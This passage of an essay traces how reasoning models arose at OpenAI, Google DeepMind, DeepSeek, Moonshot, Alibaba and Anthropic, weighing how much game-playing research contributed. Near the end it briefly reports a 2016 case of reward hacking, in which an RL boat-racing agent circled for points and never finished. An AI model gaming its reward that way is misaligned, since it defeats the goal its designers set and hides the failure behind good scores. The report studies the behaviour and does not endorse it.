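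Brown now says he was wrong about the difficulty. He did not know at the time that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem with RL. When he later joined the company and read Sutskever's internal documents from 2021, 2022 and earlier, he was struck by how clearly Sutskever had understood what was needed.

Brown's story is some of the best evidence against the idea that he brought reasoning to OpenAI from poker. It is more believable because it doesn't flatter him, and it fits his February 2023 interview with Imbue, in which he still described a general method for language models as an open question. But it is his recollection of a private conversation more than three years earlier, and there is no account from Sutskever.

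Latent Space's hosts also repeated a rumour, which they described as unconfirmed, that Sutskever's project was code-named GPT-Zero. The name would suggest that the project was modelled on AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, but Brown did not address it. When one host implied that the project had failed, Brown disagreed. He said it had achieved some success without producing a full method, and that the reasoning models were built on that work. He added that experiments had become easier to repeat as the underlying models became faster and more capable.

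### RLSlow and the results of 2023

Pachocki writes that the first convincing results came in mid-2023 from a project called RLSlow. By his account, they made the researchers confident that they could scale up the training of reasoning models, so that a pre-trained model would learn to form its own chains of thought. He and Sidor spent that night at the office, he writes, thinking less about benchmark scores and products than about the prospect of seeing machines smarter than people in their lifetimes and how to alert others to it.

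Pachocki published this three years later, at the start of an essay arguing for extreme caution in AI development, and the memory suits that argument. That is a reason to be careful about his description of what the two men were thinking, though not to doubt that the night happened, since people often remember having been worried about something that worries them now. He gives no figures and doesn't say which pre-trained model the project used.

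Brown puts the turning point later, in about October or November 2023, when he became convinced. He remembers gradual progress before then, with "signs of life" followed by more work and better signs. He told Sequoia Capital that a model probably first outscored Hunter Lightman's special-purpose mathematics systems around the same time.

The gap of several months is not necessarily a contradiction. Brown had recently arrived, having been at Meta in February, and may not have seen the first results. He and Pachocki may also be talking about different experiments, or may have needed different amounts of evidence. If Pachocki's date is right, the project had produced its first strong results either before Brown arrived or soon after. Brown joined a project that was already under way, though he could still have influenced how much the team relied on long thinking times, as Lightman says he did.

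Lightman represents the mathematics researchers, and had been at OpenAI for about two and a half years when o1 came out. Mathematics gave the project hard problems with checkable answers, and scores to compare a new method against. Researchers needed the results of the special-purpose systems to know that a more general method had overtaken them. OpenAI still had a mathematics team, called MathGen, in 2025. Alexander Wei, a member of the team, told Scientific American that they had made a "mad dash" to prepare a model for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad after results on proofs improved quickly.

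OpenAI's reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to the description of Latent Space's interview with Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 (*IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, 2025). Most of the people in the o1 credits must therefore have joined after the first experiments, which is one reason the credits are a poor guide to who had the original ideas.

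### Disagreement inside OpenAI

Brown remembers a lot of argument within OpenAI, some of it about what the new method was for, though in hindsight it can look as if the company saw a good result and immediately backed it. Many researchers expected to run out of training text before they ran out of computing power, and they valued RL because it might get more out of limited data. Brown says that for them RL was not really about test-time compute. He now thinks the models do learn more from the same data, and that letting them think is also like having a far larger model.

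Kaiser's view seems closer to that of the researchers who cared about data. The summary of his talk in OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models* describes reasoning models as a move from data-hungry systems to ones that learn more from less data. Two people credited with o1, one of them among the four in Altman's post, explain its importance in quite different ways. Brown draws directly on his experience with poker and Go, while Kaiser's explanation has more to do with a shortage of data for pre-training.

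The other argument was over resources. OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and short of computing power, so anything it gave to reasoning had to come from other projects. Brown recalls that the decision was difficult and made some people unhappy, and that colleagues questioned whether the method would work on other kinds of problem. One researcher left for a competing lab before o1 was announced, believing that OpenAI was exaggerating the importance of its results. They changed their mind only when o1 came out and their new employer reorganised its research around it.

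Leadership may have mattered most in these decisions about resources. Several people had the idea of making models think, some of them before 2022, but a company has to decide to commit scarce compute to an idea. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI and many of its leaders believed something in this direction had to work, and that they kept investing after early setbacks. He does not say who made the decision in 2023. Pachocki and Sidor had helped run OpenAI's largest training projects, GPT-4 and Dota 2, so they were well placed to argue for scaling up a promising result.

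### Q\* and Strawberry

Outsiders first knew the reasoning work by its code names, Q\* and later Strawberry. The name Strawberry leaked before the model's release, and many people assumed it referred to a popular test question, how many r's are in "strawberry", which language models often got wrong. Brown says it was a coincidence, and that the team had worried about a leak when the question began to spread. As far as Lightman knows, someone needed a code name and someone else in the room was eating a box of strawberries.

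The leaks confirm that the project existed before September 2024 and that its name changed, but they don't show who started it or what method it used. Pachocki's essay mentions neither Q\* nor Strawberry, so RLSlow could have been an earlier name for the same work, one part of it, or a separate experiment that the larger project absorbed.

### Where the accounts agree

| Speaker | Starting point or turning point | What the speaker emphasises | Record from the time |
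|---|---|---|---|
| McGrew | Test-time compute in 2020, reasoning in 2021 | A plan that was clear after GPT-3 | The 2021 verifier study |
| Parascandolo | 2021 | Asking a model to think in steps | His slides |
| Brown | A conversation in late 2021; convinced in autumn 2023 | Thinking time | His February 2023 interview |
| Lightman | Mathematics work from about 2022; convinced during the o1 project | A general method overtaking special ones | His 2023 study of step-by-step rewards |
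| Pachocki | Mid-2023 | Scaling | None |
| Altman | No date | Pachocki, Sidor, Sutskever and Kaiser | The GPT-4 credits and the 2017 podcast, for the earlier projects only |

The speakers give different dates because they are describing different stages of the work. People at OpenAI were experimenting with longer thinking by 2020 or 2021, and the results became convincing during 2023. Nobody describes taking an algorithm or software from a game-playing system and applying it to language. The closest link to games in their accounts is a habit of trying the simplest method at a large scale before inventing a cleverer one. Altman writes that Pachocki and Sidor scaled up RL "as a baseline" for Dota 2, and Brown says the o1 team also tried longer thinking as a baseline. But OpenAI had applied the same habit to language models from GPT-2 onwards, so it can't be traced to games alone.

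Each speaker favours his own line of work. McGrew's story begins when he was helping to set the research plan, and Parascandolo's begins with his arrival. In his 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown traces the history of reasoning models through the annual computer poker competition, which he says became a contest to build bigger models, as language modelling later did. Each saw a different part of a project that was partly secret even inside the company, so this emphasis is not dishonest. But an account based on podcast interviews will give too much weight to researchers who enjoy giving them, and Sutskever and Tworek may have done more than the amount of published discussion about them suggests.

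Success also affects which memories people share. Brown said that much of the research on the way to o1 did not work out, and the people who did it have had little reason to describe it in public. Ilge Akkaya, an exception, told Sequoia Capital that she had been wrong several times about the route to AGI. She joined OpenAI because she thought AGI would come through robots, and changed direction when that work hit obstacles. Tworek and Zaremba came from the same robotics project. OpenAI's decision to end the project in 2020 freed some of the people who later worked on reasoning, but a history that moves smoothly from Dota 2 through GPT-4 to o1 leaves it out.

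### Later positions

Pachocki became OpenAI's research director and then, in May 2024, its chief scientist. That was four months before o1-preview but after GPT-4 and RLSlow, so Dota 2 alone can't explain his promotion. He still held the post in November 2026, when he called for industry-wide limits on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Sidor has had a much lower profile. In July 2025 he was a technical fellow, a rank only a handful of people at the company held.

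Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer during the Dota project, is now its president. He has moved towards products. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he explained the company's decision to drop video generation and build a single application for coding, chat and browsing. He also leads the company's applied organisation, as Ryan reported in November 2026 in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*.

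Two veterans of OpenAI Five hold very senior posts, one in research and one in products. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, instead came to o1 from work on language models. OpenAI closed its second robotics team in late 2026 after deciding that its general models could control robots. It put the research under Chen and the applied work under Brockman.

In the summer of 2025, Tworek credited Wei's team with the mathematical olympiad result and said the model had needed very little competition-specific work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). He left OpenAI in January 2026. Brown was still there when he gave his Stanford lecture that year. By 2025 he had moved to a team that works on getting many AI systems to cooperate and compete. This is closer to his old subject than o1 was, although he told Latent Space that he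 was no longer interested in building programs for particular games.

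## Google DeepMind's path from AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry to Gemini Deep Think

The link between games and reasoning can be tested more directly at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's researchers built AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and in 2024 they used AlphaZero's method in AlphaProof, a system that proved theorems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together finished one point short of a gold medal. In 2025 the company reached a gold-medal score with Gemini, its general-purpose language model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

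### AlphaProof

AlphaProof writes formal proofs in a language called Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta, Laurent Sartran and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. It has four steps:

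1. People have written too few Lean proofs to train on, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. About a million problems became 80 million formal statements, a figure that Nature Asia (2025) gives in a Japanese press release.
2. For each statement, AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof. Its moves are tactics, Lean's term for proof steps such as induction.
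3. When Lean's checker accepts a proof, training makes the language model more likely to find proofs like it.
4. If a test problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates variants of it and repeats steps 2 and 3 on those until it can solve the original.

The translations didn't have to be perfect, because a mistranslated problem was still a Lean statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving. For the competition, people translated the six problems by hand, since a mistranslation would have meant proving the wrong theorem.

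Proofs also required a change to AlphaZero's search, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaProof. For example, a proof by induction that n² + n is even for every whole number n splits into two smaller proofs, one for n = 0 and one showing that if the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. AlphaProof needs both proofs, whereas a Go player needs only one good move, so the search values the split according to the harder proof.

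One problem can have hundreds of thousands of variants in step 4, according to slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2024) relayed examples from Pushmeet Kohli, who advised the project: AlphaProof might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. AlphaProof creates its own easier problems to practise on, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to supply them for their theorem provers. AlphaZero had nothing comparable, since its network did not change during a match.

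At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Students work in two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

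Hand translation and so much extra time gave the systems advantages that no student had. But AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* accepts that the proof is correct but calls it uninspiring, because it works through one case after another without a unifying idea. According to Nature Asia's English press release (2025), AlphaProof's developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

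AlphaProof is the clearest case so far of a games method moving into mathematical reasoning, along with some of the method's developers. Like OpenAI's theorem provers, it depended on a pre-trained language model.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry's developers trained it without RL, even though its name resembles AlphaZero's. Its main component is a symbolic engine, a program that starts with the facts given in a problem and applies fixed rules until it can deduce nothing more. Some proofs also need a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, you can draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner, which divides the triangle into two matching halves. AlphaGeometry's language model proposes such additions, and the engine tries again with each one.

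The engine also produced the training data. It deduced everything it could from random diagrams, then worked backwards from each fact to find the premises and extra points its proof needed. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report that the language model learned from about 100 million of these examples in the original system and about 300 million in AlphaGeometry 2. They describe the new dataset as an order of magnitude larger. The number of examples only tripled, but some of the new proofs were up to ten times as long.

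AlphaGeometry 2 had a much faster engine too. On 25 problems that the engine could not solve alone, it took an average of 3.4 seconds to make every deduction it could, compared with nearly 20 minutes for the old engine. The system also ran several searches at once and shared the facts each one proved with the others.

Chervonyi and colleagues tested the systems on 50 problems, which cover all the geometry set at the olympiad from 2000 to 2024:

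| System | Problems solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry | 27 |
| Average gold medallist | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 42 |

AlphaGeometry 2 needed to try many constructions to do well. On 26 problems that required an extra construction, its language models solved two when limited to their most likely suggestion and nine when allowed 32 suggestions. With the full search, the system solved nearly all of them.

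The original language model's contribution is less certain. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) tested a baseline that added points at random. The baseline solved 25 problems in a subset of 30, as many as AlphaGeometry had. This suggests that a good part of AlphaGeometry's success came from a fast engine and many attempts. It doesn't prove that the language model was useless, because a random method can make up for bad guesses by making more of them.

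Chervonyi and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as something that might help with the remaining problems. Of the 28 points in 2024, 21 came from an AlphaZero-style system and seven from a language model working with a rule-based engine.

### Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 olympiad

Google DeepMind also tried a third system on the 2024 problems, a version of Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language. The company wrote that the results "showed great promise" but gave no score. It announced this work seven weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, so the work did not begin as a response to that release.

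A year later this approach had become the main one. Deep Think is a reasoning mode for Gemini that Google introduced in May 2025. In July, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version had solved five of the six olympiad problems, for 35 points. It worked from the official problem statements and finished within the students' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked the solutions as they would a student's, but did not examine the model or how Google had run it. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models.

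A reasoning model usually writes a single chain of thought. Deep Think uses what Google calls parallel thinking, in which the model explores several solutions at the same time and can combine them before it answers. For example, one attempt might reach the right answer but leave a gap in the proof that another attempt fills. In one test of o1, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, a method that can't merge two unfinished proofs. Parallel thinking is a form of search in the broad sense, but nothing in Google's description resembles AlphaZero's tree search. Luong and Lockhart do not explain how the model combines its attempts.

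Google discloses even less about the RL. It trained this version with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, but the post does not name an algorithm or identify the source of the reward. The source of the reward matters more, because no program can check a proof in ordinary language as Lean checks a formal one. Google DeepMind had warned in its 2024 post that natural-language systems can produce plausible but incorrect reasoning. Human experts, another language model or AlphaProof could each have provided part of the training signal.

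The model also had high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints for olympiad questions. These may not have been necessary. Vinay Ramasesh, a member of the team, said that a Deep Think system without olympiad-specific material reached the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5%. The gold-medal version had additional training, more thinking time and parallel thinking, and Google has not published a test that separates their effects.

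| | AlphaProof (2024) | AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the proofs | Lean | A special geometry language | Ordinary language |
| Translation of contest problems | By hand | By hand | None |
| Training | Pre-training, then AlphaZero-style RL | Synthetic proofs, no RL | Pre-training and post-training, with undisclosed RL methods |
| Use of computation on a problem | Tree search and further training on variants | Several searches at once | Long reasoning along several paths |
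| Result | 3 problems, 21 points | 1 problem, 7 points | 5 problems, 35 points |
| Time | Up to three days | 19 seconds after translation | Within two sessions of 4.5 hours |

### What passed from the provers to Gemini

People working on automated proof did not necessarily see a single line of development from AlphaZero through AlphaProof to Deep Think. The abstract of a talk by Glöckle (2025), *Search, Reason or Recombine?*, presents large-scale search with RL, as in AlphaProof, and long chains of thought, as in o1, as two separate approaches that researchers might combine. Some observers also expected the formal approach to go further. Before the 2025 contest, the newsletter Lemmata suggested in *alphaproof and the imo* that AlphaProof's proof checker might make the system easier to scale up, and that AlphaProof might surprise people at the contest.

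AlphaProof made one confirmed contribution to Deep Think. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind's head of science and strategic initiatives said the company had used data generated by AlphaProof to train the model, so Deep Think learned partly from examples produced by an AlphaZero-style system. Epoch doesn't say how much data was used, and there is no published comparison with a version trained without it, so the contribution could have been anything from marginal to essential.

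Any contribution from AlphaGeometry to Google's gold-medal model is only an inference. Epoch noticed that the model solved the 2025 geometry problem mostly with abstract arguments, while OpenAI's converted it into coordinates and worked through the equations. Google's solution repeatedly used quadrilaterals whose corners lie on a circle, a concept built into AlphaGeometry's language. Training on data from AlphaGeometry would explain this, but so would training on solutions written by people, since human contestants look for the same quadrilaterals.

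Epoch also tested whether the public version of Deep Think could solve the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024. It failed all ten attempts, giving the wrong answer in nine and supporting the right answer with an invented result in the other. The problem was published before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may even have included a solution. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch kept editorial control. The public version was weaker than the gold-medal one, scoring 61% on the 2025 problems in Google's own tests, but its failure suggests that training on AlphaProof's data did not pass on all of AlphaProof's ability.

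The two medals are also a poor measure of which approach was better at proving theorems. Epoch describes five of the 2025 problems as easy to medium by olympiad standards and the sixth as extremely hard. The gold-medal models from Google, OpenAI and Harmonic all solved the first five and scored nothing on the sixth. At least 16% of contestants solved each of those five, while about 1% solved the hardest problem that AlphaProof solved the year before. Google announced no AlphaProof result for 2025, so there is no comparison on the same problems.

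Deep Think's practical advantages were clearer. It needed no translators, took hours instead of days, and Google could offer a version of it to paying subscribers. These advantages would have given a company good reason to prefer the general model even if the formal prover could have solved as many problems.

### Programming contests and research mathematics

In September 2025, Deep Think took part in the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where university teams have five hours to solve 12 problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that it solved ten, which would have placed it second among 139 teams. It solved eight of them within a total of 45 minutes. The ten included a problem that no university team solved, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts.

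Lin and Cheng's post describes the method in more detail than the olympiad announcement does. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their work based on all the attempts. Google had used RL to train Gemini on some of the hardest programming problems, letting it learn from feedback on its results. Tests on code can provide a verifiable reward, so this looks more like R1-Zero's training than AlphaZero's, although Google doesn't say which algorithm it used.

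By February 2026 the same team was working on research problems. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) described an agent called Aletheia in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*. A generator writes a candidate solution, and a verifier checks it for errors. A reviser corrects small errors, but if the errors are serious, the generator starts again. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which saved mathematicians time. The verifier works in ordinary language, so it can make mistakes that Lean's checker would not. The closest precedent in earlier language-model research is OpenAI's 2021 work on verifiers for school mathematics, though that system did not revise its solutions.

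Google tested the agent, Aletheia, on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved four without human help. On the team's own scale of significance, which runs from 0 to 4, the team rated three of these solutions level 0 and one level 1. Aletheia also produced a paper on structure constants in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, which the team rated level 2, meaning publishable quality. The team claimed no results at levels 3 or 4.

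Work on formal proof continued with AlphaProof Nexus, which solved nine Erdős problems, according to a team member's post reproduced on Backlist. By then the olympiad had become too easy to separate the best models. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), drawing on Agence France-Presse, adds that Huawei also announced a perfect score. An investor who tried the same problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI said all four had solved every problem. Neither article gives a 2026 result for Google.

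### From Hubert and Silver to Luong

The change of method in 2025 came with a change of leaders. Hubert, the second author of the AlphaZero paper, had led AlphaProof with Mehta and Sartran, and David Silver, that paper's first author, had advised the project. Thang Luong set the technical direction of the 2025 effort after leading the company's other olympiad projects in 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 and the natural-language work. He had earlier worked on machine translation at Google Brain, Google's other main AI group until it merged with DeepMind in 2023.

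Google's acknowledgments for the two years show how many people worked on both olympiad teams. The 2025 team consists of Luong, Edward Lockhart and 35 other leads and key contributors.

| Group in 2024 | Leads and key contributors | Also in the 2025 team |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 19 | 4 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Natural-language system | 16 | 5 |

Three people worked on both AlphaGeometry 2 and the natural-language system, and the table leaves out Luong, who oversaw both. All of AlphaGeometry 2's main developers joined the 2025 team, compared with about a fifth of AlphaProof's. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and Silver do not appear in the 2025 acknowledgments. AlphaProof was still under development and its *Nature* paper had yet to appear, so their absence doesn't mean that they had lost an argument or left the company. Luong and Mirrokni thanked Hubert, among others, for feedback in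 2026. Silver has since reportedly left Google DeepMind.

The four who moved from AlphaProof to help build the gold-medal system included games researchers. Aja Huang was a lead programmer on AlphaGo and placed its stones on the board in its match against Lee Sedol. Lockhart, who coordinated the 2025 effort with Luong, had earlier published research on finding equilibria in games such as simplified poker. The system's technical leader, however, came from language research.

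Google's language researchers were also involved throughout the project. Quoc Le, a long-standing member of Google Brain, advised the natural-language work in 2024 and the whole effort in 2025. He co-wrote Google's 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and three of his co-authors on that paper, Denny Zhou, Ed Chi and Xuezhi Wang, appear in the 2025 acknowledgments.

The company's senior leaders fit the common account better. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the AlphaZero paper, has run the combined organisation since the merger. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, co-wrote DeepMind's early work on Atari games. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, previously led AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II. But Vinyals is hard to classify because he also co-wrote an influential 2014 paper on language with Le and Ilya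 Sutskever. Jack Rae, who worked on Gemini's reasoning before moving to Meta in 2025, had worked mainly on language models and was first author of the Gopher paper.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were senior leaders at Google DeepMind while it developed AlphaProof, Gemini and Deep Think. Their background in games may help explain why the company invested in RL for mathematics, but it can't explain why the company relied on an AlphaZero-style prover in 2024 and a general language model in 2025.

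## Reasoning models at Anthropic, DeepSeek and other labs

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had researchers who had worked on game-playing AI in senior posts, so neither lab shows what would have happened without them. Other labs had different histories. If a team with no background in games trained a similar reasoning model, that background was not necessary, though it may still have helped OpenAI train one first.

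The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba released early reasoning models in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI released theirs in February 2025. DeepSeek has published the most detail about its methods and who was responsible for them.

### DeepSeek before o1

DeepSeek is an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek released the 7-billion-parameter model described in *DeepSeekMath*. Much of the work went into finding text for pre-training. The team trained a simple classifier to recognise mathematical web pages and ran it over Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When the classifier selected more than a tenth of a site's pages, people searched the site for mathematical pages it had missed and added them to its training examples.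 After four rounds, the team had 35.5 million pages, or about 120 billion tokens.

RL played only a small part in the model's gains at this point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the pre-trained model got 36.2% right, slightly more than Minerva, a Google model 77 times larger. Training on worked solutions raised the score to 46.8%, and RL with GRPO raised it to 51.7%. RL therefore added about five of the fifteen points gained after pre-training. It also raised the score on a Chinese test from 84.6% to 88.8%, although the RL problems were all in English, so the model had not merely learned the format of those problems.

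In August 2024, a month before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the theorem prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Its training again used GRPO, this time with a verifiable reward from Lean's proof checker. By then DeepSeek had the algorithm and the type of reward it would use for R1, but it had not yet shown that a general language model trained this way would learn to write long chains of thought and correct its own mistakes.

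### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek showed this with R1-Zero in January 2025. It started with a far larger model, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. On the 2024 AIME, RL raised the model's accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy and answer length both jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

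DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate before RL began. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn, and might make it less likely to find better methods of its own. AlphaGo's successors trained without human games for a similar reason, though R1-Zero still started from a model pre-trained on human text.

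R1, the version meant for users, did start with examples. DeepSeek reported scores for each stage of its training, which allows a comparison with R1-Zero:

| Model | Training added | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reasoning RL | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | More imitation, including general writing | 78.1% | 62.1% |
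| R1 | RL on reasoning and on preferences | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1's extra training stages put it only two points ahead of R1-Zero on mathematics but more than tripled the score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests. Most of the AlpacaEval gain in the last stage probably came from its reward models for preferences. The methods used to train chatbots made R1 pleasant to use (R1-Zero tended to mix Chinese and English in one answer), but they contributed little to its mathematical ability.

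*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to reviewers' comments by clarifying what kinds of data it had used and describing the model in less human terms. Peer review makes the paper a better source than most company reports, although the reviewers could not repeat the training themselves.

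### The people behind R1

Unlike OpenAI's page for o1, R1's credits describe what the main contributors did. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that RL on final answers made long chains of thought emerge, and then created R1-Zero. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO, wrote the first version and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Zhibin Gou proposed the unusually loose clipping.

R1 was largely the work of the team behind the 2024 mathematics model. All 11 of that model's authors appear in R1's credits, and nine are among its 18 core contributors (assuming that "Y. Wu" is Yu Wu). Wang, Zhihong Shao and Qihao Zhu, three of the earlier paper's four core contributors, worked on it as interns from Peking University or Tsinghua University. Wang was first author of the 2023 paper on Math-Shepherd, a method for scoring the steps of a solution without human labels. Guo, the fourth, co-wrote the 2020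 paper on CodeBERT, a language model for program code. Their backgrounds were in language, mathematics and code, and OpenAI's verifier papers came from researchers with similar backgrounds.

Song may be an exception. A Junxiao Song was joint first author of *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020), which describes a program for the video game StarCraft II, trained by deep RL with about a tenth or less of the computation used for DeepMind's AlphaStar. The shared name does not prove that this is the same person. If it is, the inventor of R1's learning algorithm had earlier worked on game-playing AI, and DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample than people often assume.

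Even then, the case for the influence of game-playing research would be limited. R1-Zero's two creators would still have come from work on language and code, and another algorithm could probably have replaced GRPO. In DeepSeek's own small test, PPO came close to GRPO after the researchers adjusted one setting, and Moonshot got comparable results with a different algorithm.

When DeepSeek revised the paper in January 2026, it marked five contributors as having left, none of whom were among the 18.

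### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot published its report on Kimi k1.5 within days of DeepSeek's paper, so neither company could have copied the other's. Their methods were similar. Moonshot described long answers and better policy optimization as the key elements, and it did not use Monte Carlo tree search, value functions or process reward models. It reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME, almost the same as R1-Zero's.

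The recipes began differently. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a comparison of the two models, notes that Moonshot trained k1.5 to imitate long chains of thought before applying RL. RL then led the model to devise its own strategies, as it had with R1-Zero, so the imitation stage seems optional.

Moonshot's founder and chief executive, Zhilin Yang, is a language-model researcher who co-wrote Transformer-XL and XLNet, two well-known designs from 2019. The full author list, reproduced in *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), has more than 90 names in alphabetical order, so it doesn't show who led the RL. But two of the names, Qucheng Gong and Yuxin Wu, also belong to researchers who worked on games at Facebook. Those researchers co-wrote *ELF* with Tian and others. It introduced a platform for RL in strategy games, including a miniature StarCraft that ran at 40,000 frames a second on one laptop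 core. Gong also co-wrote *ELF OpenGo*, with Ma, Pinkerton and others, which reproduced AlphaZero as open software that beat top professionals 20–0.

As with Song, a matching name doesn't prove identity, but it would not be surprising if all three matches were correct. Video games and board games were the standard test-beds for deep RL for most of the 2010s, so a lab that hired anyone with deep RL experience was likely to hire someone who had worked on games. Finding such a person in a list of 90 is therefore weak evidence that games mattered. It would be stronger evidence if that person had led the work.

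Junyang Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team when it developed the reasoning model QwQ, had worked on pre-training models for language and images. The team released a preview of QwQ in November 2024 and the full version, QwQ-32B, in March 2025. It trained the full version first on mathematics and programming, using a program to check answers and a server to run code against tests, and then on general tasks. Alibaba reported that the 32-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as DeepSeek's R1.

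The technical report on Qwen3, the team's next generation of models, illustrates how little RL a well-prepared model needed by mid-2025. After imitation training on long chains of thought, the largest model's AIME score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 RL steps on 3,995 problems. R1-Zero had needed 10,400 steps, though it started from a much lower score. By then the Qwen team could also read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published accounts of their methods.

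### Anthropic

Anthropic's first reasoning model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* calls it the company's first model explicitly trained to do better by using more tokens in its answers. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had used RL to teach this, but it did not publish the algorithm or the source of the rewards.

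OpenAI had presented o1 as a separate model. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead had a mode for longer reasoning that users could switch on and off. Developers could also set a "thinking budget" to limit how long the model worked on a problem. For o1, Nathan Lambert had been unable to tell from OpenAI's chart whether anyone could choose the thinking time. According to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, Anthropic put less weight than other labs on competition problems and more on practical programming.

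Anthropic's founders came mostly from language-model and safety research at OpenAI. Four of them, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2020 paper that measured how language models improve with size, data and compute, with six others. Brown was also first author of the GPT-3 paper.

Amodei and Brown had both worked on deep RL before that. They were two of the three OpenAI researchers on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. In 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, another future co-founder, had described an RL agent in a boat-racing video game that kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. They were using games to study how a badly chosen reward goes wrong, not to produce a champion. Anthropic's founders had used games in their research, but calling them game-playing researchers would be an exaggeration.

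It is harder to say who leads RL at Anthropic, as three of its job advertisements describe the work without naming the person in charge. *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)* describes a team called Horizons that led the company's RL research and had contributed to every Claude model, with a large effect on the programming ability and autonomy of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A later version, *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)*, refers instead to several RL teams and credits them with similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The third and latest advertisement describes an RL organisation whose goals include training Anthropic's main production model.

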